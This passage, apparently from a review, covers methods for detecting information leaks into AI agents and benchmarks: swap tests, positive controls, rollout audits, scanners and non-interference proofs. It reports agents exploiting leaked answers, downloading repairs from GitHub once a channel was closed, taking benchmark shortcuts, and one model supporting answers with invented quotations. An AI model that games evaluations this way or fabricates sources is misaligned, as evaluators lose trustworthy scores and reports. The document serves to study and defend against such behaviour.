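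To confirm the cause, they replaced the three lines with the reference version, and the difference fell to exactly zero in both models. A Zamba2 model with random weights also leaked from position 256, so training had not created the leak.

Two other models, Jamba-tiny and Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, showed differences of around 0.00001. The researchers also added noise of increasing size to the later input instead of swapping a token. In Zamba2, the change at earlier positions grew about 300-fold as the noise increased from 0.0001 to 1. In the other two models, the change never rose above about 0.000015, and the researchers attributed it to rounding. The later input did affect the earlier numbers in those models, but apparently not in a way that could carry much information.

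The Zamba2 leak is in the computation graph, the fixed sequence of calculations that the code performs whatever the weights are. Any difference at an earlier position is a fault, and the result should hold for other checkpoints that run the same code. By contrast, when an observation field contains the opponent's card, the card is one of the network's inputs, so some activation will almost certainly change with it. Whether the actions change depends on what the network learned. An auditor has to test the actions again for each checkpoint, because a clean result for one is only weak evidence about the next.

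The result also applies to only one way of running the models. The faulty lines are in the general version of the code, which runs when optional GPU packages are missing. Kim and colleagues couldn't install those packages, so they don't know whether the faster version that uses them leaks. They also didn't measure whether the leak raises either model's scores. Of the five claims, they established that a path exists, that it delivers the hidden information in one configuration, and that the network's outputs depend on that information, but not that the leak affected a published result.

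The study is a preprint from a company, VIDRAFT, and no independent team seems to have replicated it yet. The researchers reported the Zamba2 bug to the library's maintainers and published the faulty lines and the correction, so a replication should be easy. The evidence for the bug is strong because the correction removed the leak completely. The comparison between methods uses faults that the researchers designed themselves.

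The test does not cover the code that language models ordinarily use to save results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Kim and colleagues switch this saving off so that both runs follow the same code. SemanticDiff's *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, a record of a code change in the same library, describes a separate bug in the saved-results code. When the program processed several new tokens in one call, some layers ignored the saved results and started again from zero. The output at one position could therefore depend on whether later tokens were in the same call. Comparing runs with and without saved results could catch this, but when Kim and colleagues tried such a comparison, it raised a false alarm on a correct model.

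### When zero means "not audited"

A difference of zero can also mean that the test isn't working. The test returned zero at every layer of three Falcon-H1 models, which looked like clean results. Kim and colleagues then planted their usual 24 faults in each model, and the test found none of them.

The models had loaded incorrectly and weren't responding to their input. Their outputs looked plausible but were identical for the two texts, even at the position where the texts differed. A network that does not respond to its input will pass any test for unwanted dependence. The researchers did not find out why the models had loaded this way, and recorded them as "not audited". Since then, they have accepted a clean result only if the test also finds planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model.

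They didn't apply the rule consistently. In the later tests with longer texts, they could not plant faults in some models because of the format of those models' layer outputs. These included Falcon-H1-1.5B, although by then it was responding to its input. The study lists it as clean, with a warning that such results are provisional, but under the rule it should be "not audited". The reference Mamba-2 code did pass its positive control.

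Positive controls are harder to arrange for a leak that depends on learned weights. If an auditor writes the opponent's card into a spare input of a trained poker network, the network may not react, because it never learned what that number means. The lack of a reaction therefore doesn't show whether the test works. To check that the recording and comparison work, the auditor could instead make one layer's output depend on the card, as in the language-model trials. A fuller control is to train a second network with the leak deliberately open, confirm that it plays better than the permitted information allows, and check that the test flags it. In the noisy game, the mask-following network would serve this purpose.

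### Swapping the hidden card in Leduc poker

Hu and colleagues make the comparison one step earlier, on what the agent observes. They checked 774 game states in Leduc poker and found none in which the policy's input exposed the opponent's card. In a larger check, they replayed recorded games and altered the hidden fields while keeping the player's permitted information the same. They compared a hash of the observation before and after each change. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does. None of the 25,549 hashes changed.

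As a positive control, they also planted five kinds of violation of the information rules, with 512 groups of simulated games for each kind, and their checks rejected every group. Without this result, the 25,549 unchanged hashes might only have meant that the program was altering a field that nothing used.

If changing the hidden information leaves the observation identical down to the last bit, a network that computes its action probabilities only from its observations and memory must give the same probabilities. This holds for any weights, so the auditor doesn't need to run the network. In the states it covers, comparing observations therefore rules out more than a test of one checkpoint could. The comparison doesn't cover information that entered the weights during training, and it assumes the network has no other inputs.

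That last condition can fail if a program passes both players' observations through the network together to save time, and one layer subtracts the average of the two from each. Changing the opponent's card then changes the player's output even though the player's observation stays the same. An auditor who compared only observations would miss this, but comparing every layer's output would show that the difference starts at the averaging layer.

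Hidden information can also bypass the observation through random numbers. A policy that gives two actions equal probability needs a random number to choose between them. If the program derives that number from the full state of the game, the choice may vary with the opponent's card even though the probabilities don't. Hu and colleagues prevent this by generating the policy's random numbers from a key that identifies only the run, the group of games, the branch being played and the step. An auditor who compares only probabilities would miss this kind of leak, so the manifest should list the source of the random numbers as a channel.

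### A message from another episode

If an auditor can't change the hidden information and recompute the leak, for instance because the simulator is a closed program, they can still replace the leaked value before it reaches the network. But the choice of replacement matters. If the card field always held a card during training, blanking it out may make the network play badly just because the input is unfamiliar.

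Wu and Xiao use a yoked control to avoid this problem. They train pairs of agents on a cooperative task in which each agent sees only its own private state and must describe it to its partner using single tokens from a vocabulary of seven. The environment also sends each agent an echo of its message, which may not match what the agent meant to send. Wu and Xiao want to know whether the agents learn to notice mismatches or only react to having an extra input.

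In the yoked control, the echo line carries a token that the same agent sent in a different episode. Each token still appears about as often as before, but the echo is now unrelated to the current message. A behaviour that relies on comparing the echo with the message should fail, while one that only needs some token on the line should continue.

The echo is permitted information, and the study isn't about leakage, but its method is easy to apply to leakage tests. In the noisy hidden-bit game, the auditor would replace each mask entry with the entry from another randomly chosen game, which has the same effect on the scores as replacing it with a fair coin flip.

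In a richer game, a card borrowed from a random hand may be one the player already holds, which again creates an impossible input. The auditor can avoid this by borrowing from a hand with the same permitted information, which amounts to the restricted shuffle described earlier. If the leaked value changes during an episode, the auditor should borrow the whole sequence from one episode, because mixing steps from several would destroy its pattern over time.

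Wu and Xiao add a second control because the environment may have helped the agents by marking which input is the echo. They deliver both agents' tokens in unlabelled slots and shuffle the order, so each agent has to work out which token is its own. When a network reacts to a leaked field, an auditor could similarly vary the field's position to test whether the network recognises the protected value or only reads a fixed position in the input. If the reaction disappears, the network is more likely to be reading a fixed position. The leak is real either way, but a network that relies on one position will probably lose its advantage once a developer rearranges the observation.

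## Evidence from agent runs and from retraining after a fix

To change hidden information and compare two runs, an auditor must know which value to change and replay the situation exactly. This is rarely easy with agents that work on a computer, because one attempt can take hundreds of commands and the protected answer may be in a file nobody thought to list. The auditor can instead read recorded rollouts for signs that the agent received or used protected information. They can also close a channel, then rerun the agent or train a new one and see how the score changes.

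### What a rollout can show

A rollout shows directly what information reached the agent. If the text returned to a coding agent contains the name of a hidden test, the code path that leaked it ran in the real configuration, so the auditor doesn't need to work out which options were on. The log often also shows whether the leaked value gave the agent new information, because it records what the agent had already seen.

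Dependence is harder to establish, since a log doesn't show what the agent would have done without the leak, but sometimes the agent's work leaves little doubt. In one SWE-Bench-Verified transcript published by Mohl and colleagues, the model opened a later change in the project's version history and then wrote the same repair, including the same comment. A programmer who hadn't seen that change would be very unlikely to word the comment the same way. A single log can't establish an effect, because an effect is a difference between two scores.

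*Avalon-M1* describes training a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. Every one to three days during training, its developers audited the rollouts from 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. They extracted a record of every tool result, error and reason for stopping, and ran automatic checks on these records.

In one check, the developers searched for suspicious patterns, such as commands that read the grader's files, downloads from code-hosting sites, and feedback that resembled a reference answer. In another, they took the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the edit history, and examined what it did. The second check can reveal a leak that no search pattern describes, but only if the leak produces a high score. The developers confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

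They made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The largest category, with 60 repositories, was leaked reference material such as answers and hidden test names. Each repository with at least one such fix counts once, however many of its tasks leaked. The categories overlap, and fixes to shared software don't count. The figure therefore measures how widespread the fault was among repositories, not how many rollouts contained a leak or how often the model benefited.

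Some of the leaks were blatant. In SWE-rebench V2, a collection of software-repair tasks, every failed submission returned the names of all the hidden tests and whether each had passed. SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working code, left each bug as an uncommitted change in the version-control system, so one command displayed the bug and another removed it. In 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the finished program was still on the repository's main branch.

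A code review could miss such faults because no line of the environment's code copies the answer anywhere. A function that reports test results is working as intended, and version control keeps old files by default. Rollouts revealed many kinds of fault first, but this wasn't a fair comparison of the two methods. The developers had audited the environments before training began, so the rollout audits mostly counted faults that those earlier checks had missed.

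When developers closed one channel, the agents often used another. After the developers removed the later version history from OpenSWE, another set of repair tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its repair from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others scored 0.05. The gap is so large that the leak probably explains most of it, but the agents chose whether to download, so the two groups may also have differed in task difficulty or persistence. To measure the leak's effect, the developers would have had to run the same tasks with the download blocked.

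Rollouts are least useful for detecting leaks from the model's memory. In a cricket-betting environment, the agents won 61.8 per cent of their bets, while the odds in a well-calibrated market implied 57.5 per cent. The developers suspect that the model remembered some results from its original training data, but skill or luck could produce the same figure, and no event in the log would show which explanation is correct.

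### Exposure and use

Auditors who read the same rollouts can report very different rates of leakage, depending on whether they count exposure to protected information or use of it. Mohl and colleagues count exposure. They define a ground-truth access failure as one in which unintended information that would help the model succeed is "available to the model", so that it could pass without doing the intended task. Every task in the easy version of CORE-Bench gives the model all the code, which can contain the answer, so their reviewers marked every run as at least a potential violation, whether or not the model used it.

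*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that build a statistical model to predict which hospital patients will die. The prediction has to work at admission, but the data includes columns whose values are known only later, such as length of stay. A run counts as a leak if the agent selects at least one of these columns.

To detect this, the researchers give each column an availability label, which is 1 if its value exists at the time of prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A column computed from others takes the lowest of their labels:

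*A*(new) = min(*A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₖ)

This works like the label rule in taint analysis, since any column computed from a late column is also marked late. A "risk score" that includes the length of stay gets a 0 whatever its name, and so does a computed column with no declared origin. When the researchers gave the late columns harmless-sounding names, a blacklist of names went from catching all 10 leaks to catching none, while the availability check still caught all 10. The check relies on the declared origins, so it would miss a leak whose origin was falsely declared.

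The main experiment varied the agent's instructions and used 10 random seeds for each model and condition. AUROC, the score the agents tried to maximise, is the probability that the statistical model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The table gives the number of seeds in which the agent used a late column.

| Condition | DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
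|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: maximise AUROC, with no prediction time given | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| B: predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| C: as B, with a warning that a program will check for leaks | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not run | Not run |
| D: the program reports faults and the agent can revise | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not run | Not run |

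The explicit instruction worked poorly in August and perfectly in September. The improvement could come from the newer models or from changes to the software around them, and the raw logs from August no longer exist. A separate run with Claude Fable 5.1 used no late column under condition A or B. A simple selection program with no language model chose every late column in all 10 seeds when set to maximise AUROC, which suggests that the objective causes much of the problem in condition A.

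Every agent had the late columns in its data under every condition, so all 80 runs in August involved exposure. Only 38 ended with a late column in the statistical model. An auditor could correctly report a rate of 100 per cent by counting exposure, or 48 per cent by counting models that included a late column.

Exposure is the better measure for judging an environment, and use is the better measure for judging a particular agent or score. If a benchmark's files contain the answers, its maintainers should remove them even if every model so far has ignored them, because a later model may use them. Bao and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would avoid using the late columns. They had built exposure into every run, so counting it could not have answered their question.

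Neither measure depends on whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong. In condition A, nobody told the agents when the prediction had to be made, so they broke no rule, but the resulting statistical model would be useless at admission. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in a 2025 background page on cheating in AI evaluations that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. Condition B also tests obedience, because its agents were given an explicit instruction that they could follow or ignore.

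### Agents that don't mention the leak

Uses of leaked information can be counted only if they leave a trace. Selecting a leaked column leaves one, but a coding agent can read a leaked answer and then write an ordinary-looking solution. Mohl and colleagues planted the correct solution in test environments to develop their scanners, which are language models that search transcripts for violations. The transcripts rarely showed the contamination clearly. The agents often did the task in the normal way, and some wrote their own solution and failed.

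A model that fails with its own solution has almost certainly ignored the planted one. A pass is ambiguous, because the model might have solved the task independently, copied the answer with small changes, or used it only to check its work. The scanners flagged nearly every case when the researchers told the models to reveal their access, but leaks are easy to detect when the agent discloses them.

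The scanners did much worse on ordinary transcripts. One built on GPT-5.4 flagged 70 per cent of the runs that human reviewers considered clear violations, and one built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42 per cent. Together they flagged 75 per cent of these runs, but only 37 per cent of their combined flags were correct. Many false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. In a simulated customer-service test, for example, the GPT-5.4 scanner mistook ordinary conversation for a leak.

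These recall figures are probably too high for silent use. The reviewers read the same transcripts and could see the scanners' output, so a leak that left no trace would not count as a miss. Recall also affects how much an auditor can conclude from a clean batch. If a scanner catches a share *r* of violations, and a share *p* of transcripts contain one, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is (1 − *rp*)ⁿ. With *r* at 50 per cent, 119 transcripts without a confirmed violation would rule out a violation rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. If only one use in ten leaves a visible trace, the auditor needs about 600.

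An auditor can detect silent use by replacing the leaked answer with a recognisable wrong one and checking whether the agent submits it, which is another form of the two-run comparison. NIST describes a related approach by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built versions of common benchmarks that an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Some leading models did so in most cases. These methods don't rely on the agent's account of its own work, although an agent may behave differently on an impossible task than on a normal one.

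### When to rerun and when to retrain

The right comparison after a fix depends on what the leak influenced.

| What the leak influenced | What to do after closing it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, messages or files during the test only | Rerun the same checkpoint |
| Observations, rewards or examples during training | Train a new network without the leak |
| The choice of checkpoint | Choose again using separate data, then score the choice on unused questions |
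| The design of the test | Remake the affected decisions without looking at the leaky results |

A rerun is enough to measure the effect of a leaky prompt without retraining, because the leak did not affect the weights. The same network is rerun on the same test with only the leak removed, and the difference between the two scores is the leak's effect. A difference also shows that the agent's behavior depended on the leak through its inputs, since the leak could not have changed the score without changing what the agent did.

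If the leak was open during training, rerunning the old network without it can give a misleading score. That score may be lower than the score of a network that never had the leak, as happened with the mask-following network in the noisy hidden-bit game. Measuring what the leak contributed through the weights requires training a new network from a point before the leak began.

Retraining is often too expensive when the answers were in a language model's original training data, but developers can change the questions instead. *Avalon-M1* describes a catastrophe-insurance environment in which historical storms were slightly altered so that the model could not recognise the season and recall what happened next. The developers fixed environments during training and continued with the same model, so whatever the earlier leaks had taught it may have remained in its weights. Their audit provides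 strong evidence that leak paths existed and that leaked information reached the model, and some evidence that the model used it. But they did not train a second model to measure the leaks' effects, so the audit doesn't show how much better or worse the final model would have been with clean environments from the start.

Bao and colleagues removed the leak by dropping the late columns, then retrained the statistical model that predicts deaths, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. They did not retrain the language model that chose the columns. They measured the result by AUPRC as well as AUROC. AUPRC averages a model's precision over different levels of recall, so it is higher when the patients the model ranks as highest-risk do die.

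On artificial hospital data, a baseline agent's AUPRC fell from 0.45 to 0.27. On records from 12 Chinese hospitals, the AUPRC of a model built by a language-model agent fell from 0.28 to 0.14. On 430,731 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, the leak had added 0.38 to AUPRC but only 0.07 to AUROC.

The two scores differ so much because deaths are rare. In MIMIC-IV, 2 per cent of patients died. If a model wrongly gives its highest risk scores to 1 per cent of the survivors, it raises about half as many false alarms as there are deaths. This hardly changes AUROC, which compares deaths with all survivors, but it greatly reduces precision. A researcher who checked only AUROC could have judged the leak nearly harmless.

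### The answers in the datasheet prompt

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) tested agents that look up values, such as a sensor's supply voltage, in manufacturers' datasheets. An agent passed if its answer matched the datasheet. Late in development, a code review found that the prompt contained the answers.

The answers had reached the prompt through two channels. The program that wrote the prompt copied in the full specification of each question, including the correct value, the passage where it appeared and the tolerance used in scoring. The question writers had also paraphrased many answers in a free-text description. A data-flow graph would easily show the first channel but would probably miss the second, because there would be no reason to label the description as protected along with the answer field.

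Ye and Lin replaced the copied specification with a short list of permitted fields, rewrote the descriptions, added 12 automatic tests to stop the leak from returning, and reran all the experiments. The models' weights did not depend on the prompt, so no retraining was necessary. After the fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 answered all 25 questions correctly in each of three repeats, while Qwen3.6-27B answered 23, 19 and 15. The paper gives no scores from before the fix, so the effect of the leak is unknown.

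The leak may also explain how a Qwen model passed earlier in the project without opening the datasheet. The model couldn't open it because a setting meant to control the format of its answer had blocked its tools. Ye and Lin explain this, but not how the model knew the right values. Those runs came before the fix, so the model probably took the values from the prompt. When a later Qwen model had neither the document nor the leaked answers, it answered five questions and got them all wrong.

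Claude also answered questions from memory. Without any document, it answered 17 of the 25 questions and got seven right, supporting each correct answer with an invented quotation. A reader who trusted the quotations would have concluded that Claude had read the datasheet.

While the leak was present, the researchers had chosen the questions, the text that a correct answer must contain and the minimum confidence that the agent had to state. Rerunning the models could not undo those choices. If they had set a threshold because leaky runs passed it, that choice would still affect the new scores, much as the choice of checkpoint affects a trained agent.

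As a check, a second person who had not seen any runs rederived the required text from the datasheets. The numbers agreed for 21 of the 25 questions. Of the other four, one differed only in units, one was a copying error by the second person, and two had no answer. The same check failed for the confidence thresholds because the instructions were ambiguous, but the thresholds decided only one of the 74 archived results that the researchers could examine. The leak therefore probably did little damage to the scoring rules, although nobody independently repeated the selection of questions.

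### A second leak in the recipe experiment

Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, found a leak because an experiment gave an unexpected result. The experiment tested how language-model agents recover when a recipe-conversion service rejects their request. One version of the service returned a generic error, another explained the problem in plain English, and a third added the exact correction in a structured form. Only the third version was supposed to reveal the correction to the agents.

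In an early run, the plain explanation worked about as well as the structured correction. Canedo and Chethan found that the explanations already contained the corrections, such as the brand of certified flour the agent had to use. Removing them should have widened the gap between the two versions, but the gap didn't widen as expected. They later found that the agent's prompt in every version of the experiment included notes that the task's author had written for the experimenters. One read that the agent "should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream".

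After fixing both leaks, Canedo and Chethan ran each model 30 times per version, with these success rates:

| Model | Generic error | Explanation | Explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The paper describes the earlier result only as a rough tie, so these figures can't be used to measure the effect of either leak. The leaks did affect the conclusion, though, since the structured correction now had a clear advantage for both Claude models.

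If a score doesn't change after a fix, the agent may still be getting the same information through another channel, such as a redundant field. The agents that switched from version history to GitHub found such a channel on their own.

Searching for leaks only when a result disappoints is also risky. If the first fix had produced the expected gap, Canedo and Chethan might never have found the second leak, and the success rates for the first two versions would have stayed too high. The project now runs a program before each experiment, regardless of earlier results, that searches every field visible to the model for known corrections. The program will miss any paraphrase that nobody listed.

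### Seeds and matched controls

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a single rerun can't separate the effect of a fix from luck. Bao and colleagues observed no leaks in 10 runs, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true leak rate still extended to 31 per cent.

Bao and colleagues gave the agents the same ten artificial datasets under each condition, and this matching makes the small sample more informative. Under the explicit instruction, GPT-4o stopped using late columns on six datasets and started using them on none. If the instruction made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. DeepSeek-chat changed on only one dataset, which is no evidence of an effect.

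In the recipe experiment, the structured correction raised GPT-4o mini's success rate by 13.3 percentage points, but with 30 runs per version, that gain is only about one standard error. A gap of that size would reach two standard errors with roughly 110 independent runs per version. The 30 runs were three attempts at each of ten tasks, so they contain less information about new tasks than one run on each of 30 different tasks would.

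Retraining adds another source of variation. In Li and colleagues' robot experiment, only 5 of the 16 policies trained without a leak learned to choose the right slot. If a developer closes a leak, trains one new policy and sees it fail, the cause may be an unlucky seed. It is better to train several policies with the leak and several without it, using the same seeds, code and amount of training. Comparing the new policies with an old published agent would mix the effect of the fix with every other change made since that agent was trained.

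The fix can also interfere with legitimate work. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the test questions and answers. Some of the drop could have come from losing access to legitimate material on the site. A useful control would be to block the site for comparable questions whose answers were never there. If the score falls on those questions too, that much of the original drop isn't due to the leak.

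## Proving that a leak is absent

Two runs that differ only in the opponent's card can prove that an agent has a leak, even if every other test finds none. Proving that an agent has no leak is much harder, because a run that finds no leak covers only the inputs, settings and checkpoint that the auditor tested. Static analysis has its greatest advantage here, since a proof about the code can cover runs that nobody has tried.

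### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and finds no leak. If each test had a probability *p* of revealing one, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no leak in 300 runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of runs would reveal one. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean runs, and no number of runs can lower it to zero.

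The rule also requires the test runs to come from the same distribution as the runs the auditor's claim covers. For example, a poker server might send an error message containing the full game state whenever a player's clock runs out. On the auditor's fast computer, this happens once in 100,000 hands. A test of 300 hands will almost certainly miss it, and the 1 per cent limit will still be correct for that computer. But if the developers then enter the agent in an online tournament over a slow connection, the clock might run out in 20 per cent of hands, and the agent would receive the opponent's cards each time. Further training could make this worse, because an agent trained to win might learn to let its clock run out.

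The auditor would have needed about 300,000 hands on the fast computer for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one timeout. Some triggers never occur in the test distribution. The leak in the Zamba2 language model could not appear in a 48-token text, so testing a million such texts would not have revealed it.

### A complete search of 4,096 prompts

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often a limited search misses leaks. They studied secrets leaking out of a model rather than information leaking into an agent, but in both cases an auditor must search many situations for a few bad ones.

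Researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorize fictitious 16-character secrets and to refuse requests for them. With eight secrets and three levels of refusal training for each model, there were 48 cases. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role described in the prompt and the form of output requested. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones made the model reveal the secret.

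In 30 of the 48 cases, at least one prompt worked. An auditor who tried 256 randomly chosen prompts in each of these 30 cases would, on average, find no leak in 41 per cent of them. Most of the misses would come from 13 cases in which seven prompts or fewer revealed the secret. If *w* of *N* prompts leak, a random sample of *B* prompts misses them all with probability

C(*N* − *w*, *B*) / C(*N*, *B*)

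where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With a single leaking prompt, a sample of 256 misses it 94 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts.

After 256 clean prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2 per cent on the share of prompts that leak, or about 48 out of 4,096. The exact limit for sampling without repeats is 46. A model with 46 leaking prompts is not safe against someone who is looking for them. Feng and Stiller point out that this kind of limit applies to the average risk over the sampled prompts, not to the worst prompt.

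Favouring prompts that resembled earlier successes found about 28 per cent of the leaking prompts within 256 tries, compared with 6 per cent for random selection. But it was no better than random selection at finding out whether a case leaked at all, because there were no earlier successes to match until the first leak was found.

Even the complete search covered only one way of running the model. When the researchers ran the same 4,096 prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, 31 cases leaked, one more than before. In the extra case, a single prompt revealed the secret, and only when the model processed it in a batch. An earlier search with different prompts had also recovered that secret. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the one-at-a-time runs that the model could not leak it.

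### Non-interference

An auditor can rule out a leak in every run by proving non-interference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described for computer security in 1982. A program has non-interference if changing the protected information can never change a given output.

For an agent, the output could be the observation. Let *F* be the function that builds it from the permitted information *x*, the protected information *h* and the program's random draws *r*. Non-interference requires that

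*F*(*x*, *h*, *r*) = *F*(*x*, *h′*, *r*)

for every *x* and *r*, and for every pair *h* and *h′* that is possible given *x*. In words, if two situations differ only in what the agent isn't supposed to know, the agent must receive exactly the same observation in both.

Changing the opponent's card and comparing the two observations checks this equation for one pair of values. Two-player Texas hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals before anyone has made a bet. If the observation function reads only the player's own hand, the public cards and the betting so far, the equation holds for every deal, and an auditor can establish this by reading the function.

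If the network receives only this observation, the proof rules out dependence through its inputs for every checkpoint, including future ones. The hash comparison in Leduc poker also held for any weights, but only in the states it covered.

The auditor has to decide which information the agent is permitted to see. The betting history can vary with the opponent's card, but it is public, so it belongs in *x* and the equation holds it fixed. Security researchers call this kind of intended release declassification. An auditor who allowed nothing the agent sees to vary with the opponent's card would have to reject every poker program.

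Non-interference is also slightly stricter than requiring that a field add no information. Suppose a field reports the hidden bit, but a secret coin flip decides whether to reverse the bit first. With the coin held fixed, the field changes when the bit changes, so the equation fails. But an agent that never learns the result of the flip gains no information about the bit from the field.

### Soundness and Rice's theorem

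A static analysis is sound if it misses no flow of the kind it models. When a sound analyser reports nothing, the program satisfies non-interference for those flows. An analyser that tracks values may not model how long the program takes to run. If a game server responds more slowly when the opponent has more legal moves, an agent with access to a clock could learn something about the opponent's position that this analyser would not report.

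Abstract interpretation, a theory from the late 1970s, provides a standard way to build a sound analyser. The analyser tracks descriptions that are certain to include the exact values, such as "between 0 and 10" or "may depend on the hidden bit". *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains that an analyser built this way is sound by construction, provided that it starts from a correct account of what each statement in the language does. However, a description can also include values that never occur, which leads to false alarms. More precise descriptions reduce these false alarms, and Astrée, an analyser for critical C code, combines over 40 kinds of description.

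Better descriptions can't remove every false alarm, however. Consider this program:

```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
mask[2] = bit
```

The loop checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the loop runs forever and the program never copies the bit. If it is false, the bit eventually reaches the mask. An analyser that could always tell whether a program leaks would have to settle the conjecture.

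Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1951. Rice's theorem states that if the answer to a question about what programs do when they run is yes for some programs and no for others, no analyser can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about how the code is written, such as whether the word "bit" appears in it.

An analyser that always finishes must therefore make mistakes on some programs or decline to answer. A sound analyser treats uncertain cases as possible leaks, so it would flag the program above even if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Soundness alone is easy, since an analyser that flags every program is sound, but it is hard to also accept most of the clean programs that people actually write.

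### A checker for trading strategies

Restricting the programming language can make it easier to prove that a leak is absent. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) does this for trading strategies. Developers test a strategy with a backtest, which simulates the decisions the strategy would have made in the past. If the backtest uses data that became known only after a decision, the strategy will look better than it could have been in real trading.

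Fonseca defines look-ahead-freedom as the requirement that, at every decision time *t*, a strategy make the same decision on any two sets of data that agree on everything available by *t*, even if they differ on what became available later. This is non-interference, with the later data as the protected information.

The definition depends on when data became available, not on the period it describes. A company's profit for March might become public in May, and the company might correct the figure a year later. A simulated trade in April that uses the profit figure involves look-ahead, and so does one in June of the same year that uses the corrected figure.

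The checker passes labels from value to value, as taint analysis does, but here the label on a value is the latest time at which any of the data behind it became available. For a value calculated from *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the rule is

A(*z*) = max(A(*y*₁), …, A(*y*ₙ))

and the checker accepts a decision at time *t* only if the label on everything it uses is no later than *t*.

Suppose a strategy decides at noon using the average of the 11 a.m. price and the closing price, which becomes available at 4 p.m. The average gets the label 4 p.m., so the checker rejects the strategy. The checker would still reject it if a programmer relabelled the closing price as a noon price, because relabelling doesn't change when the data became available. A strategy may query a database for what was known at noon, since the query returns only records available by then.

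Fonseca proves that every pipeline the checker accepts is free of look-ahead, where a pipeline is the full sequence of steps from data to decision. Checking time grows linearly with the pipeline's length, as long as the availability expressions stay simple. These guarantees apply to a restricted language in which the time data becomes available can't depend on the content of other data.

Fonseca argues that without that restriction, no checker can decide for every pipeline whether it is free of look-ahead. The proof resembles the Goldbach example. It uses a pipeline that simulates another program step by step and relabels a future price as available now if that program stops. The pipeline is supposed to leak only if the program eventually stops, which no checker can determine in general.

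The published proof appears to have a gap. Under the paper's rules for running a pipeline, a label doesn't stop a value from reaching the decision, so this pipeline would leak whether or not the simulated program stops. An easy repair is to make the date of a database query depend on whether the program has stopped.

But a similar argument works inside the restricted language if its values can be large enough to hold the simulation. An ordinary calculation could ignore the future price until the simulated program stops, then use it. The restriction therefore doesn't make look-ahead-freedom decidable, contrary to the paper's claim. The checker can always finish because it rejects any pipeline in which a future value might reach the decision, including some clean ones. This doesn't affect the proof that accepted pipelines are clean.

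### Results on 53 pipelines

Fonseca compared the checker with two runtime detectors on 33 leaking and 20 clean pipelines. For a sample of decision times, the two-run detector changes the future data and checks whether the decision changes. The tiling detector runs the pipeline on shifted windows of data and checks whether the outputs are consistent.

| Method | Leaks missed, of 33 | Clean pipelines rejected, of 20 |
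|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 0 (0%) | 15 (75%) |
| Two-run detector | 18 (54.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Tiling detector | 33 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

Some of the 15 clean pipelines that the checker rejected subtracted a future value from itself, which always gives zero. The rest passed a future value to an operation that ignores it. The checker doesn't examine what an operation does with its inputs, so it can't rule out that the future value affects the result. Fonseca proves that no sound checker with this limitation could accept these pipelines. The checker accepted the other five clean pipelines, in which the availability time was written as the earlier of the present and the next time step.

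Fonseca built the pipelines to be difficult for these methods, so the error rates don't show how the methods would perform on ordinary code. In some of the leaking pipelines, the leak occurred only between the times that the two-run detector sampled. Testing every decision time would have caught those leaks. In others, the future value mattered only if it crossed a threshold, and the detector's standard change didn't push it across. The checker's 75 per cent false-alarm rate doesn't represent ordinary code either, because Fonseca chose most of the clean pipelines to contain patterns that the checker can't recognise as harmless.

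The checker missed none of the 33 leaks, as the proof predicts, so this result is mainly evidence that the software implements the method correctly. Fonseca applies the rule of three to these cases and reports an upper limit of 9.1 per cent on the miss rate. That limit has little meaning because the cases are not a random sample of leaks.

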